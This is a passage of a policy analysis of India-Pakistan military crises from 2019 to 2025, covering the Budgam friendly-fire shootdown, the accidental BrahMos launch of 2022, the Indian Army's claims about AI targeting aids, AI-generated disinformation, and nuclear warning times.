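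The story has weaknesses. Pompeo calls his Indian counterpart "him", but The Wire (2023) notes that India's foreign minister at the time was a woman, Sushma Swaraj, so it is unclear whom he spoke to. Neither India nor Pakistan had commented on the claims when the memoir appeared. Pompeo also takes much of the credit for the United States, writing that no other nation would have done what the Americans did that night. Yusuf and Zeb partly support him, as they also describe the United States convincing both sides that neither was contemplating nuclear deployment. Yet Yusuf judged in 2019 that the risk of nuclear war had stayed extremely low. Both views can be right if each side feared preparations that the other was not making.

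The accounts conflict on several other points.

| Disputed point | Pakistani version | Indian version | American version or role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft lost on 27 February | India lost a MiG-21 and a Su-30 | India lost a MiG-21 and shot down a Pakistani F-16 | None given in Pompeo's account |
| The missile threat | Pakistan knew of the plan and warned of a heavy reply | India denied deploying missiles at the time; Modi later called the threat real | In one version, the US national security adviser passed the threat to Islamabad |
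| Nuclear preparations | Bajwa denied any and suspected India | An unnamed official suspected Pakistan | Neither side was preparing for nuclear war |
| Release of the pilot | A voluntary gesture, suggested by the army chief | Pakistan gave way to the missile threat | Washington urged both sides to end the crisis |

The dispute about the pilot matters for future crises. If India's leaders think the missile threat worked, they have a reason to repeat it, and if Pakistan's leaders think they ended the crisis from a position of strength, they have little reason to give way next time. Yusuf's emphasis has shifted. In 2019 he wrote that the United States persuaded Pakistan to announce the release, while the 2026 paper traces the idea to Pakistan's army chief. Both could have contributed.

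### The helicopter shot down at Budgam

Political leaders had hours to think during the crisis, but the air-defence crew at Srinagar, the main Indian air base in the Kashmir valley, had only a few minutes and destroyed one of their own side's helicopters.

On the morning of 27 February, India detected more than 25 Pakistani jets along the border, and its forces feared that armed drones might be coming too, Kashmir Observer reported. During the air battle about 100 kilometres away, an Mi-17 transport helicopter took off from Srinagar with six air force personnel on board. Air traffic control called it back to base. A defence ministry official, quoted in The Wire's *Elections Over, IAF Moves to Confirm ‘Friendly Fire’ Brought Down Budgam Chopper*, said the controllers should have sent it somewhere safer.

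The journalist Bhartesh Singh Thakur reported the times that a court martial later accepted. At 10:10 Group Captain Suman Roy Chowdhury, the base's chief operations officer, assigned an incoming object 23 kilometres away to a missile unit. At 10:14 the unit's Israeli-made Spyder missile hit the helicopter over Budgam district, killing all six people on board and a civilian on the ground, Kifayat Hussain Ganie. The missile took about 12 seconds to arrive, according to The Pioneer, and the crew, who had been in the air for about ten minutes, had no way of knowing they were under attack.

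Several safeguards should have prevented this. Military aircraft carry an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) transponder, which answers a coded radio query from the ground. The helicopter's was off. In July 2017, air force headquarters had ordered all aircraft flying north of latitude 32 degrees to keep theirs on. But ThePrint's *IAF probe confirms 27 February Budgam chopper crash* reports that crews at Srinagar habitually switched them off because the signal interfered with civilian aircraft transmissions and because an enemy might use it to identify them.

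Friendly aircraft were also supposed to approach the base through a narrow air corridor, so that missile crews would recognise them by their route. Shukla (2019) reported in *IAF findings that India shot down own helicopter put on hold* that the helicopter came in from outside this corridor. At ranges of up to 20 kilometres, the missile crew could see their target only as a blip on a radar screen. An officer at the base had to be satisfied that any target was hostile before permitting the crew to fire.

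The air force already had the information that would have saved the helicopter. Air traffic controllers were in contact with its crew and knew it was coming back. The air force's regional command network, which monitors aircraft coming from Pakistan, had not marked it "red", the label for an enemy. But the missile crew thought it was a drone. One of ThePrint's sources described a "complete lack of coordination", and The Pioneer could not establish whether the officer who cleared the launch had asked air traffic control about friendly aircraft.

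This failure is harder to excuse because there was time to ask the controllers a question. Four minutes passed between Chowdhury's assignment of the target and the shootdown. At 240 kilometres an hour, a normal speed for such a helicopter, a target 23 kilometres away would take nearly six minutes to reach the base. By Lewis's figures, an Indian Pralay missile would take about as long to reach Islamabad.

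The public waited months for an official explanation. Shukla reported in April 2019 that senior officials had told the air force to hold back the findings until after the national election, which the air force denied. By August, news outlets had reported that the inquiry blamed friendly fire, but they disagreed on whether it held two, four or five people responsible. In October, the head of the air force admitted a "big mistake". The court martial finished only in April 2023. It found Chowdhury guilty on five of nine charges, including letting the helicopter take off without its transponder on, and ordered his dismissal. The senior air traffic control officer received a severe reprimand. Chowdhury's dismissal still needed the air force chief's confirmation, and a High Court had forbidden the air force to carry it out while his case there continued, according to ThePrint's *Military Court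 orders dismissal of IAF officer for shooting down own chopper*.

### What an aid would have made of the same track

A track-identification aid connected only to the radar might well have made the same mistake as the crew. Its data would have shown a slow, low-flying object heading for an air base, outside the safe corridor and with no transponder reply, on a morning when everyone expected drones.

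Much would have depended on how the aid treated the missing reply. Suppose, for illustration, that one in five slow objects approaching the base that morning was hostile, and that hostile aircraft never send the friendly code. If only 2% of friendly aircraft fly with their transponders off, the missing reply raises the probability that the object is hostile from 20% to 93%. If 80% do, it raises the probability only to 24%. The air force's written order suggests something like the first case, but the practice at Srinagar was closer to the second, so an aid built on the official rules would have wrongly assigned a high probability that the object was hostile.

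An aid trained on actual flights from Srinagar could have learned that an aircraft's silence meant little there. But it would have needed honest records of a practice that broke a standing order, and an air base has some reason not to keep such records.

Finer analysis of the radar echo might also have helped. Spinning rotor blades leave a distinctive pattern in the echo, so a good classifier could perhaps have reported a helicopter instead of a drone. That would have been useful because the alert concerned jets and drones. But Pakistan also flies Mi-17s, so the type of aircraft alone could not establish whose it was.

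A link to air traffic control would have helped most. Software with access to the controllers' information could have matched the radar track to a helicopter that had left the same base minutes earlier, and warned that the two sources conflicted. This takes little or no machine learning, and a shared display might have done as well. But the link requires connecting systems that different countries built at different times. The Week reported that, after the accident, the air force was examining whether the Israeli missile could have avoided the Russian-made helicopter if the two had been compatible.

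The base fired on the helicopter even though the regional network had not labelled it an enemy. Officers may have thought the "red" label was missing because the network's information was incomplete, or they may never have checked. A decision aid that only withheld the hostile label would have had the same problem. A message such as "friendly helicopter in this area, contact air traffic control before firing" would have been harder to overlook.

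### The missile that landed near Mian Channu

On 9 March 2022 the Indian Air Force accidentally launched a missile that crashed near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu. It was a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) describes what Pakistan's air force said it tracked that evening.

| Pakistan time | Position and course of the object |
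|---|---|
| 18:43:43 | Near Sirsa, 104 km inside India, flying southwest at two and a half to three times the speed of sound |
| Between these times | Turns northwest after 70 to 80 km |
| 18:46:45 | Crosses into Pakistan |
| 18:50:29 | Crashes near Mian Channu, after 124 km over Pakistan |

Pakistan tracked the missile for three minutes before it crossed the border and for a little under seven minutes in all. Its military called its performance "perfect", but it may have missed about the first third of the flight. Indian officials said the launch took place near Ambala, about 175 kilometres from where Pakistan first detected the missile, near Sirsa. The Federation of American Scientists considers Ambala the more likely launch site because it has a known BrahMos base nearby and Sirsa does not. At the reported speed, the missile would have covered that distance in three to four minutes. Some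 delay in detection is expected given the limits of ground radar, but Pakistan's map did not indicate that any of the flight was missing. Indian defence sources also disputed the rest of the path.

Pakistani officials said the missile had probably been heading for an Indian firing range before it suddenly turned. Indian sources said it was following the route it would have taken in a war, but that "certain factors" had kept any target out of danger. If the Indian sources were right, an aid comparing the track with known Indian war plans might have correctly found a good match and raised a false alarm that India had begun an attack.

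Pakistan did not try to shoot the missile down. Officials explained that different measures apply in peacetime and in times of escalation. Pakistan's reasons for not retaliating are partly inferred. The missile was alone and unarmed, and it damaged some civilian property but injured nobody. The two countries were not in a crisis, and Pakistan could examine the wreckage within hours. As a precaution, its air-defence centre suspended all military and civilian flights for nearly six hours and reportedly put front-line bases and strike aircraft on high alert until 14 March.

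Pakistani officials said India did not use the military hotlines that exist for such emergencies. India's first public statement came on 11 March, two days after the launch and a day after Pakistan held a press conference about it. Until then, the people who knew the launch was an accident had left Pakistan to work that out from a radar track and some debris. DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022) reported that the statement blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance and called the incident "deeply regrettable".

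The explanation changed in August, when the air force said after an inquiry that three officers had caused the launch by departing from standard procedures, according to Janes (2022). The government dismissed all three. The Federation of American Scientists had already pointed out that India had a financial motive to prefer human error as the explanation, because it had agreed in January to sell BrahMos missiles to the Philippines for about $375 million. This motive does not make the inquiry wrong, and later court documents add some detail to its findings.

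Those documents exist because one of the dismissed officers, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, sued. In its reply, reported by The Economic Times, the air force said that the "combat connectors" of the missiles on a mobile launcher had remained plugged into a junction box, although the crew should have disconnected them before the vehicle moved. The inquiry heard 16 witnesses and blamed Sharma and two others. Sharma alleges that an air commodore and a squadron leader overrode safety messages on the screen and ignored a bright red warning about firing a live weapon. The air force replied that the air commodore was not responsible for the unit's operations and called the allegations against him baseless. In a later filing, described in The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024), Sharma added that the procedures did not make clear who had to disconnect the missiles, and that the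 commanding officer had changed the exercise from one missile to three without telling him.

If Sharma's allegation is true, the launcher's software gave a correct warning and the people using it dismissed it, perhaps because they thought they were running a drill. The Pakistani analyst Atia Ali Kazmi cites the same allegation as a reason to doubt that the launch was an accident. The public evidence fits carelessness better, since a deliberate attack with one unarmed missile on no particular target would have achieved very little. But Kazmi's reaction shows how a true account of an accident can look suspicious to the other side, especially when it arrives late and in pieces. According to The Wire, the Indian government's lawyer told the court in March 2023 that the launch "could have led to a situation of war".

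### When waiting was cheap

There is no public evidence that an AI aid shaped any of these decisions, but the cases help show what one could contribute because they involved different kinds of error. At Budgam, the air-defence crew misidentified a helicopter. Near Mian Channu, Pakistan was broadly right that a supersonic missile had come from India, but its radar could not establish whether anyone had meant to send it. A better classifier might have saved the helicopter, but it would have added little to Pakistan's understanding of the missile, and a high confidence score could have made an attack seem more certain than it was.

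Waiting was also much less risky for some people than for others. After Balakot, Pakistan's leaders could wait for daylight because the bombs had already fallen and the Indian aircraft had gone. In 2022 they could wait for the wreckage. The delay brought better evidence in both cases, and both countries' practice of recessed deterrence may have made waiting easier. The officers at Srinagar had to consider that an armed drone might reach them within minutes. They could not wait until they were certain, but they could have used the time they had to check. For a crew in that position, an estimate of how many minutes remain before they must fire might be more useful than a more precise probability that the target is hostile.

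Two cases of Pakistani restraint are too few to show that Indian and Pakistani leaders can be relied on to wait, and in both the damage turned out to be slight. The Federation of American Scientists calls the outcome in 2022 very lucky and warns that the same accident during the 2019 crisis could have been far more dangerous.

By Bisaria's account, Pakistan had information on the evening of 27 February 2019 that India was preparing nine missiles. If the stray missile had crossed the border that evening, a well-designed aid would have used this information and reported a much higher probability of attack than on a quiet evening in 2022. The alarm would have been false even though the aid had used the evidence correctly.

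## The 2025 conflict and the first reported use of AI targeting aids

In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days with missiles, drones and artillery. An Indian general later said AI had helped his army find its targets during the campaign, which India calls Operation Sindoor. India had never before fired cruise missiles at Pakistan, Pakistan had never fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India, and neither had used drones to do serious damage to the other.

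Both governments made claims that outsiders could not confirm. In the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), the political scientist Christopher Clary checked official statements against satellite images, debris and press reports within three weeks of the ceasefire. In *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, McClafferty (2026) added 30 interviews with Indian and Pakistani experts, former diplomats and former officers.

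### Fifteen days and eighty-eight hours

On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people in a tourist meadow near Pahalgam. A little-known group called the Resistance Front claimed the attack and then withdrew the claim. India regards the group as a front for Lashkar-e-Taiba, a Pakistan-based militant organisation, and accused Pakistan of sponsoring it. Pakistan denied this, called the attack a false-flag operation and offered to join an investigation. India refused. Former Indian officials told McClafferty that their experience after the 2008 Mumbai attack had made them sceptical of joint inquiries.

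India first responded by suspending the treaty that governs the waters of the Indus, expelling diplomats and closing the main land crossing. Pakistan closed its airspace to Indian aircraft and stopped trade. India fired missiles on 7 May, fifteen days after the attack.

Raman (2026), in *The Velocity Gap Between Pakistan and India*, attributes most of the delay to the need for proof that India could present publicly. Indian intelligence quickly decided who was responsible, but the evidence that satisfied the government was not yet good enough to show to the world. Lawyers, diplomats and military planners also worked through separate offices, often one after another. Ladwig (2026), in *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor*, writes that India settled its targets and timing only in early May. An aid that found targets in seconds would have saved little of this time, because finding targets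 did not cause the delay.

The fighting itself lasted about 88 hours. The times below are Indian, half an hour ahead of Pakistan's.

| Indian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 May, 01:05–01:30 | India strikes nine sites that it calls terrorist camps. An air battle follows. |
| Night of 7–8 May | Drones and some missiles attack northern and western India. Pakistan denies sending them. |
| 8 May, morning | India attacks Pakistani air-defence radars, including one at Lahore. |
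| Night of 8–9 May | A second drone raid on India, and more Indian attacks on radars. |
| 9 May, 21:30 | The American vice-president, J.D. Vance, telephones Narendra Modi to warn of "dramatic escalation". |
| 10 May, about midnight | India intercepts a missile near Sirsa, reportedly a Pakistani Fatah-II. |
| 10 May, from about 01:40 | India strikes at least 11 air bases and other military sites. Pakistan fires ballistic missiles and larger drones at Indian bases. |
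| 10 May, 09:15 | Pakistan's director-general of military operations calls his Indian counterpart, who does not answer. |
| 10 May, 13:15 and 15:30 | The two officers speak, and on the second call agree to stop. |
| 10 May, 17:00 | The ceasefire takes effect. |

Ladwig puts a second wave of Indian strikes, which hit bases at Sargodha, Jacobabad and Bholari, at about ten in the morning, after Pakistan first tried to use the hotline. India officially says the officer missed the call because he was in a meeting. Clary thinks it more likely that the government was deciding what he should say.

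Each side also lost track of what the other thought it was doing. India described its attack on the radars as a reply "in the same domain, with the same intensity". But Pakistan had publicly denied the drone raid that provoked the attack, so Pakistanis saw a new act of aggression, and their military spokesman said that India had "lost the plot". Clary doubts that, by the last night, either government could have known whose turn it was to retaliate.

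One episode may have been a warning error. At about 01:45 Pakistani time on 10 May, Pakistan's spokesman announced that India had fired six missiles that all came down in Indian Punjab. Nobody has found evidence of this. Clary suggests that Pakistan may have wanted a pretext for firing its own ballistic missiles. Alternatively, its forces may have misread real signs of the coming Indian attack, which reached the Nur Khan air base less than an hour later.

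### Disputed losses

| Disputed point | Pakistani account | Indian account | Outside assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian aircraft lost on 7 May | Six | "Initial losses", with no number | Evidence for up to four (Stimson Center); at least two (Ladwig) |
| Deaths in the strikes of 7 May | 40 civilians | More than 100 terrorists | Few militants were likely to be there, since Pakistan expected an attack (Stimson Center) |
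| Drone raids of 7–9 May | None | Several hundred drones | Raids took place, with little effect (Stimson Center) |
| Damage to Indian bases on 10 May | "Major damages" at 15 air bases | Limited damage at four places | No clear damage in public images (Stimson Center) |

NBR's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* also counts four Indian aircraft lost: a Rafale, a Mirage, a MiG-29 and a Sukhoi-30. The cause of the losses is uncertain too. Some analysts credit Pakistan's Chinese air-to-air missiles and others its ground-based missiles. Clary does not rule out friendly fire, because India shot down one of its own helicopters in 2019.

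The Carnegie Endowment's *Military Lessons from Operation Sindoor* (2025), which largely accepts the Indian account, reports that India shot down at least five Pakistani jets and an early-warning aircraft. Clary found India's earlier claims to have downed Pakistani aircraft plausible but unsupported. If outsiders cannot establish how many fighters crashed, they are unlikely to be able to check how often a secret AI program located a gun.

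### What the Indian Army says its AI did

The main source is a press briefing on 6 October 2025 by Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the army's information systems during the fighting. He said the army had combined 23 applications to give a single picture of operations, intelligence and logistics. According to The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets*, the system put live feeds from drones, radars, satellites and other sensors on one screen for the commander.

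The central aid was the Electronic Intelligence Collation and Analysis System (ECAS), which combined intelligence from different sources and helped locate targets. An army with suitable receivers can locate a radar or military radio while it transmits, and can often recognise the same set later by its frequency and signal pattern. Sahni said that India had collected such signatures for 26 years, and had also recorded where each piece of equipment had moved and which Pakistani unit used it. The army trained a model on this archive and combined it with live data to estimate where a particular gun or missile unit would be. Guns do not transmit, so the model presumably infers their positions from their units' radios and radars.

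Small language models, compact versions of the models behind chatbots, also helped collate and analyse the data. Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025) quotes Sahni as saying that AI helped to assess threats and review events from the previous three hours. Heat maps at a joint control centre helped commanders decide where to send resources. Gunners need wind forecasts for long-range fire, and a weather application provided them for areas up to 200 kilometres inside Pakistan.

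ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation* reports that the tools shortened the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to hitting it, while keeping a "human in the loop". Sahni did not explain what that person checked, how long the check took or how often it led to a rejection.

ECAS probably did not choose the targets that carried the most nuclear risk. Air bases do not move, and India has known for decades where Pakistan's are. The camps India struck on 7 May were also fixed sites. By the Carnegie Endowment's count, India fired fewer than fifty weapons to achieve its aims. A model that predicts where guns and missile units are would have been most useful to army artillery along the Line of Control, the military boundary that divides Kashmir. Shelling there killed more than 50 people. But the air force and navy could use the same data, and India has not published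 a list of the strikes that relied on it.

### What "94 percent" could mean

Sahni's best-known claim is that the system was 94% accurate. The Tribune gives the figure as "more than 94 per cent", ThePrint as 94, and Rediff as "over 90". The reports also differ on what it measures. In the Tribune it describes how well the system located guns and missile units, while in Rediff it follows a remark about tracking enemy sensors and the units that use them. The weather forecasts reach 48 hours ahead in one report and 72 in another, so the exact wording of these reports is not very reliable.

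None of the reports defines accuracy, and an officer could truthfully describe two very different aids as 94% accurate. Suppose there are 100 Pakistani guns in an area. One aid might mark 50 positions and get 47 of them right, which would waste few shells but leave 53 guns firing. Another might find 94 of the guns by marking 200 positions, of which 106 are wrong, so more than half of the shells would go to the wrong place.

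It is also unknown how close a location estimate had to be to count as correct. An estimate within 50 metres may be accurate enough for a guided shell, but one within five kilometres is useful mainly for directing a drone's search. Timing also affects an estimate's usefulness, since a mobile launcher can leave before the strike.

It is also unclear how the army knew the true positions. If it relied on pictures taken after strikes, it learned only about places it had chosen to hit. If it tested the model on its own archive, it measured how well the model predicts Pakistan's usual habits, and armies change their habits in war. Pakistani crews had reason to change theirs in May 2025, because India was attacking radars with drones that home in on radar signals. Ladwig thinks these attacks encouraged Pakistan to keep its radars quiet. If Pakistani units transmitted less, the model would have had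 to rely more on old data.

South Asian Voices warns of the danger of old data. In the 2026 war against Iran, an American strike that reportedly relied on outdated information hit a school in Minab and killed nearly 170 civilians. The article recommends that India and Pakistan regularly audit their target archives, and that operators check any dual-capable target against several sources. Checking several sources matters because the 94% accuracy figure does not show what the errors were. Striking an empty field by mistake might do little harm, but striking a missile launcher with a nuclear role could be disastrous. Because such launchers are rare, most identifications of them could be wrong even if the 94% figure were well defined.

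The Tribune adds that the army modified the electronic-intelligence application "in record time" during the operation. This was impressive engineering, but it meant officers used a version nobody had tested for long, which Probasco and colleagues advise against.

The system may have worked very well, but the only public evidence is one number from an official who had been responsible for the system, without a comparison to what experienced analysts would have achieved alone.

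### Air defence, Pakistan's forces and plans since the war

India's air-defence network probably did more than ECAS to limit the damage from Pakistani attacks. The army's Akashteer system connects its guns and missiles to the air force's Integrated Air Command and Control System. Ladwig describes how the two systems combined optical sensors, brief use of radar, electronic intelligence and reports from civilians into one live picture. Pakistan sent an estimated 300 or more drones in the first large raid and about 600 in the second. Many were cheap decoys, apparently meant to make Indian crews switch on their radars and reveal their positions. India's crews countered many of the small drones with jamming and old anti-aircraft guns.

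Neither Ladwig nor the Carnegie Endowment describes this network as AI, and connecting sensors does not require machine learning. The network does address part of the failure to share information at Srinagar in 2019. The Spyder, the type of missile that hit the helicopter, is now part of the common picture, along with Indian and Russian systems.

Much less is public about AI in Pakistan's forces. The air force opened a centre for artificial intelligence and computing in 2022, and the army's cyber command reportedly counts AI among its priorities. South Asian Voices found no operational detail comparable to Sahni's. Pakistani officers credited their success in the air battle of 7 May to a better understanding of the electromagnetic environment, the radar and radio signals in the area. Some outside analysts think a radar aircraft guided the missiles by data link while the fighters that fired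 them kept their own radars off, which gave Indian pilots only seconds of warning. That would also be networking, which may or may not have involved AI.

Both countries have announced more since:

- India adopted an "AI roadmap" for its armed forces after the conflict. Sahni said in October 2025 that a large language model built for the military would be fully working in about six months, which would have been April 2026. The army is also developing a single AI platform for operations, intelligence, logistics and training.
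- Pakistan's air force held an exercise in February 2026, Gold Eagle, that according to official statements centred on AI-enabled and networked operations.
- Pakistan has created an Army Rocket Force Command, which brings its conventional missiles and armed drones under one commander, apart from the nuclear forces.

Raman expects the new rocket force to let Pakistan strike within hours of the start of a crisis, and believes that separating it from the nuclear forces makes this safer. The separation might reassure Indian officials, but it would not help a radar crew identify an incoming missile, which looks the same whichever force commands it. Raman wants India to respond by preparing evidence, legal advice and military plans at the same time, so that authorising force takes hours instead of days. India would still need to establish who was responsible before it struck. But the fifteen days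 in 2025 also gave other governments time to intervene and India time to discover any mistake, and a faster process would remove most of that time.

### The claim of 30 to 45 seconds

Nur Khan air base is in Rawalpindi, close enough to Islamabad that the explosions woke people in the capital. Pakistan's nuclear planners, the Strategic Plans Division, have offices a little over a kilometre from the base. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif, told a Pakistani news channel that the military had 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether the incoming BrahMos cruise missile might be nuclear. NDTV's *Had 30-45 Seconds To React* (2025) reported the remark on 3 July, nearly eight weeks after the strike.

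Sanaullah gave no radar track, detection time or launch point. He is a politician who was arguing that India had taken a terrible risk, and a short time helps that argument. His numbers can still be roughly checked against physics.

A BrahMos flies at up to about three times the speed of sound, or close to one kilometre a second, so it would cover 30 to 45 kilometres in 30 to 45 seconds. Nur Khan is roughly 80 kilometres from the nearest part of the Line of Control, and there is no evidence that Indian aircraft crossed into Pakistani airspace, so even the shortest flight would have taken about 80 seconds. If Sanaullah was right, Pakistan detected the missile, or at least recognised it as one, when it had already covered half the distance or more.

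Such late detection is plausible if the missile flew low. The distance at which a ground radar can detect an object above flat land is approximately

d ≈ 4.1 (√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometres and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antenna and the object in metres. With the antenna at 15 metres, a missile at 15 metres comes into view at about 32 kilometres, and one at 50 metres at about 45. These distances match Sanaullah's claim almost exactly, though they depend on the assumed heights. A missile ten kilometres up would be visible from more than 400 kilometres away. Pakistan tracked the stray BrahMos of 2022 for nearly seven minutes, probably because it was flying high.

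Radars nearer the border, or on an aircraft, should have given Pakistan more time than a radar beside the target. But India had spent the previous two days attacking Pakistani radars, and Clary suggests that Pakistani crews may have reduced their transmissions to avoid attracting more drones. India presented those attacks as a restrained alternative to bombing air bases, but they may also have cut the time Pakistan had to identify what came next.

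In those seconds, an AI aid could have identified the type of missile from its speed and height. It could not have answered Sanaullah's question, because a radar track does not show what kind of warhead a missile carries. The best available evidence was debris found in Pakistan, which suggests that India had used BrahMos missiles with conventional warheads on 7 May, so another BrahMos three nights later was probably conventional too.

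### The alarming intelligence and the cancelled meeting

On 8 May Vance said that the war was "fundamentally none of our business". By midday the next day, Washington time, he was speaking to Modi by phone. CNN reported that American officials had received "alarming intelligence", which they have never publicly described.

Vance called at 21:30 in India, about four hours before the heavy strikes on Pakistan's air bases began and more than ten hours before any news of a meeting of Pakistan's nuclear command, so neither the strikes nor that news could have prompted the call. Clary offers two possible explanations. American intelligence agencies may have seen Pakistan preparing its Fatah ballistic missiles, although he doubts that this alone would have been alarming enough. Or they may have detected a change in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

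A later Wall Street Journal report, cited by McClafferty, said instead that the United States had received intelligence on 9 May suggesting that India had fired a BrahMos at Pakistan, and that the Trump administration feared nuclear escalation. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the record, because India had apparently used the same missile two days earlier. If the report refers to the strikes on the air bases, the timing is also a problem, since they took place on the afternoon of 9 May, Washington time, hours after Vance's call. Yusuf and Zeb also connect the intelligence with those strikes, so their account has the same timing problem. The United States may have received more than one alarming intelligence report that day.

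Pakistan's own nuclear signal came the next morning. At 07:30 Pakistani time, about five hours after the strike on Nur Khan, Reuters, citing the military, reported that Sharif had called a meeting of the National Command Authority. By 10:30 the defence minister, Khawaja Asif, had said that no meeting had been scheduled. Yusuf and Zeb write that Sharif called the meeting and then cancelled it.

Between the announcement and the denial, the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, was arranging a ceasefire by telephone with Pakistan's army chief and foreign minister. Clary considers it possible that the announcement prompted the key call, but also that progress on the calls made the meeting unnecessary. Yusuf and Zeb see no notable nuclear signalling in the whole crisis. India's army chief, General Upendra Dwivedi, said in January 2026 that Pakistan had raised no nuclear threat in the talks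 between the two directors-general, according to The Tribune's *AI-driven fake content risked India-Pakistan nuclear clash* (2026).

An aid monitoring the news for signs of nuclear preparation would have found a strong one at 07:30 and a contradiction three hours later, both from the Pakistani state. No analysis of the wording could have shown whether Sharif had changed his mind, had been bluffing or had never set a time.

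### Synthetic media during the fighting

AI also affected the conflict through fabricated news. In the SIPRI paper *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Wan (2026) writes that mainstream media on both sides broadcast AI-generated content about strikes on important targets and captured territory. Wan judges that this disinformation could easily have prolonged the conflict, or possibly even led to a direct nuclear confrontation.

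In the passage on the crisis, Wan does not identify a particular fake recording or image, or a commander who believed one, and bases the description of the coverage on an article in The Diplomat. There is better evidence that the fakes took up officers' time. India's chief of defence staff, General Anil Chauhan, said that the armed forces had put considerable effort into countering false reports, and the Times of India reported that this took 15% of their time. That is a substantial loss of time in an 88-hour war, even if nobody important was fooled.

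Many of the falsehoods did not depend on AI. Indian television falsely reported that Islamabad had fallen. The most dangerous rumour was that India had bombed a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills, near Sargodha. False stories of a radiation leak spread with it, and one video said to show the strike dated from 2015. India's air force denied attacking the site, and Clary found almost no evidence that it had.

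Ladwig later wrote that satellite images confirmed Indian strikes on the entrances to an underground complex near the Sargodha air base, in an area that reputedly holds some of Pakistan's warheads. He adds that there is no evidence that India aimed at nuclear weapons. An aid that correctly identified the video as old and rejected the rumour for that reason might still have led an analyst to dismiss a real strike close to a suspected nuclear site.

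## Whether short warning forces quick nuclear decisions

In May 2025 Indian missiles hit an air base about a kilometre from the offices of Pakistan's nuclear planners. According to Ladwig, others hit an underground complex in an area that reputedly holds warheads. No outsider has documented any nuclear response. That may have been luck, or it may mean that flight times of a few minutes do not govern the decision to use nuclear weapons, because leaders would gain little by deciding before a missile lands. A false alarm from a radar classifier could start a nuclear war if leaders have to decide before impact, but if they can wait, the absence of an explosion would show them that the alarm was false.

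### Why minutes might matter

Lieutenant General Nauman Zakaria, who commands Pakistan's new rocket force and an army corps, said in May 2026 that nuclear reaction times between India and Pakistan had shrunk from minutes to seconds. News Times' *At summit, AI dangers dwarf nuclear concerns* (2026) quotes him on the "OODA loop", military shorthand for observing, orienting, deciding and acting. If the loop collapses, he said, a human cannot evaluate the situation fast enough and "people will act irrationally". Dawn's longer account of the speech, *Pakistan's 'resolute response' in May 2025 conflict debunked notion of space* (2026), reports that he blamed new technology and disinformation for compressing decisions, but gives no figure.

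Other estimates are longer. *Deterrence dynamics in South Asia* (Akram, 2026) puts the reaction time at three minutes. Akram, a former Pakistani ambassador, does not explain the number, but Mian and colleagues reached the same one in 2004 for the closest targets, and at most nine minutes for the most distant. Ballistic missiles have not become faster since. Supersonic cruise missiles are the newer problem, because they can fly low enough to give a radar crew well under a minute's warning, as Pakistan says happened at Nur Khan. "Seconds" therefore fairly describes how long an air-defence crew might have, but Zakaria does not say in either report which nuclear decision anyone would have to make in that time.

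Short warning may force leaders to decide quickly what an incoming missile carries. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* treats any window below two minutes as "non-deliberative" and argues that dual-capable missiles then force leaders to assume the worst. Sources differ on how to classify India's BrahMos cruise missile. Akram calls it a delivery vehicle for nuclear weapons, and a Russian defence-industry official has said that it can carry a nuclear warhead. A 2024 Stimson Center article reports that Indian analysts regard their country's cruise missiles as non-nuclear, but adds that deterrence depends on what the enemy believes.

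Pakistan may already be trying to reduce this ambiguity. According to Akram, it held back its Babur and Shaheen missiles in 2025 because they have nuclear roles, and it is building a separate conventional rocket force for the same reason. A rival could then infer the warhead from the missile type, as long as Pakistan kept the two types separate.

Leaders might also hurry because they expect to be killed. B. S. Nagal, a retired general who headed India's Strategic Forces Command, wrote in 2015 that destroying an enemy's leadership and command system could prevent further orders for nuclear strikes. The headquarters of Pakistan's army, navy, air force and Strategic Plans Division lie within 150 kilometres of the border. A prime minister who believes that an attack would leave nobody able to order a nuclear strike has a reason to order one before the attack lands.

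### What launching on warning would gain

Launching on warning does nothing to stop the missile that set off the alarm. The people under it die whether or not their government has fired back by then. If the attack is real, the main gain from firing early is the use of weapons, and of a chain of command, that the attack would otherwise destroy. Call that gain B. Call C the cost of launching when there is no attack, which is a nuclear war started by mistake. If p is the probability that the warning is true, launching early beats waiting only when

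p > C / (B + C)

If a mistaken launch would be a hundred times as bad as losing the weapons at risk, leaders should be more than 99% sure before they fire. If the two are equally bad, 50% is enough. No government could estimate B and C reliably, but the formula shows how each changes the certainty needed. B is small when most of a state's forces would survive an attack, so the state needs near-certainty, which a few seconds of radar data cannot provide. If a state expects to lose nearly everything, B is large and even a doubtful warning could lead it to fire. A state that hoped to destroy its enemy's remaining missiles on the ground would also have a larger B, but only if it knew where they were.

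Waiting also answers the question that no sensor can answer in flight. Within moments of impact, it is obvious whether the warhead was nuclear.

At present, the choice to launch within minutes is largely theoretical. SIPRI lists all of Pakistan's warheads as stored, so Pakistan could not launch any of them within five minutes.

### Five crises without visible nuclear preparation

Yusuf and Zeb examined Pakistan's behaviour in the military stand-off of 2001–02, the crisis after the Mumbai attack of 2008, the Indian raid of 2016 and the crises of 2019 and 2025. They found no public evidence that Pakistan had begun preparing to use nuclear weapons in any of them. They attribute this to recessed deterrence, and they regard much of what outsiders took for nuclear threats as "noise", meant largely to get Washington to intervene. In late May 2002, for example, with nearly 800,000 Indian troops mobilised,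 Pakistan tested three types of nuclear-capable missile within four days. A warning aid looking for signs of nuclear preparation could reasonably have flagged those tests.

Pakistan's stated conditions also suggest that a decision to use nuclear weapons would be slow. In January 2002 Khalid Kidwai, then in charge of the arsenal, listed four: India captures a large part of Pakistan's territory, destroys a large part of its army or air force, strangles its economy, or destabilises the country from within. None of these is likely to happen within minutes. He did not include a sudden strike on the arsenal itself, the case in which minutes would matter most.

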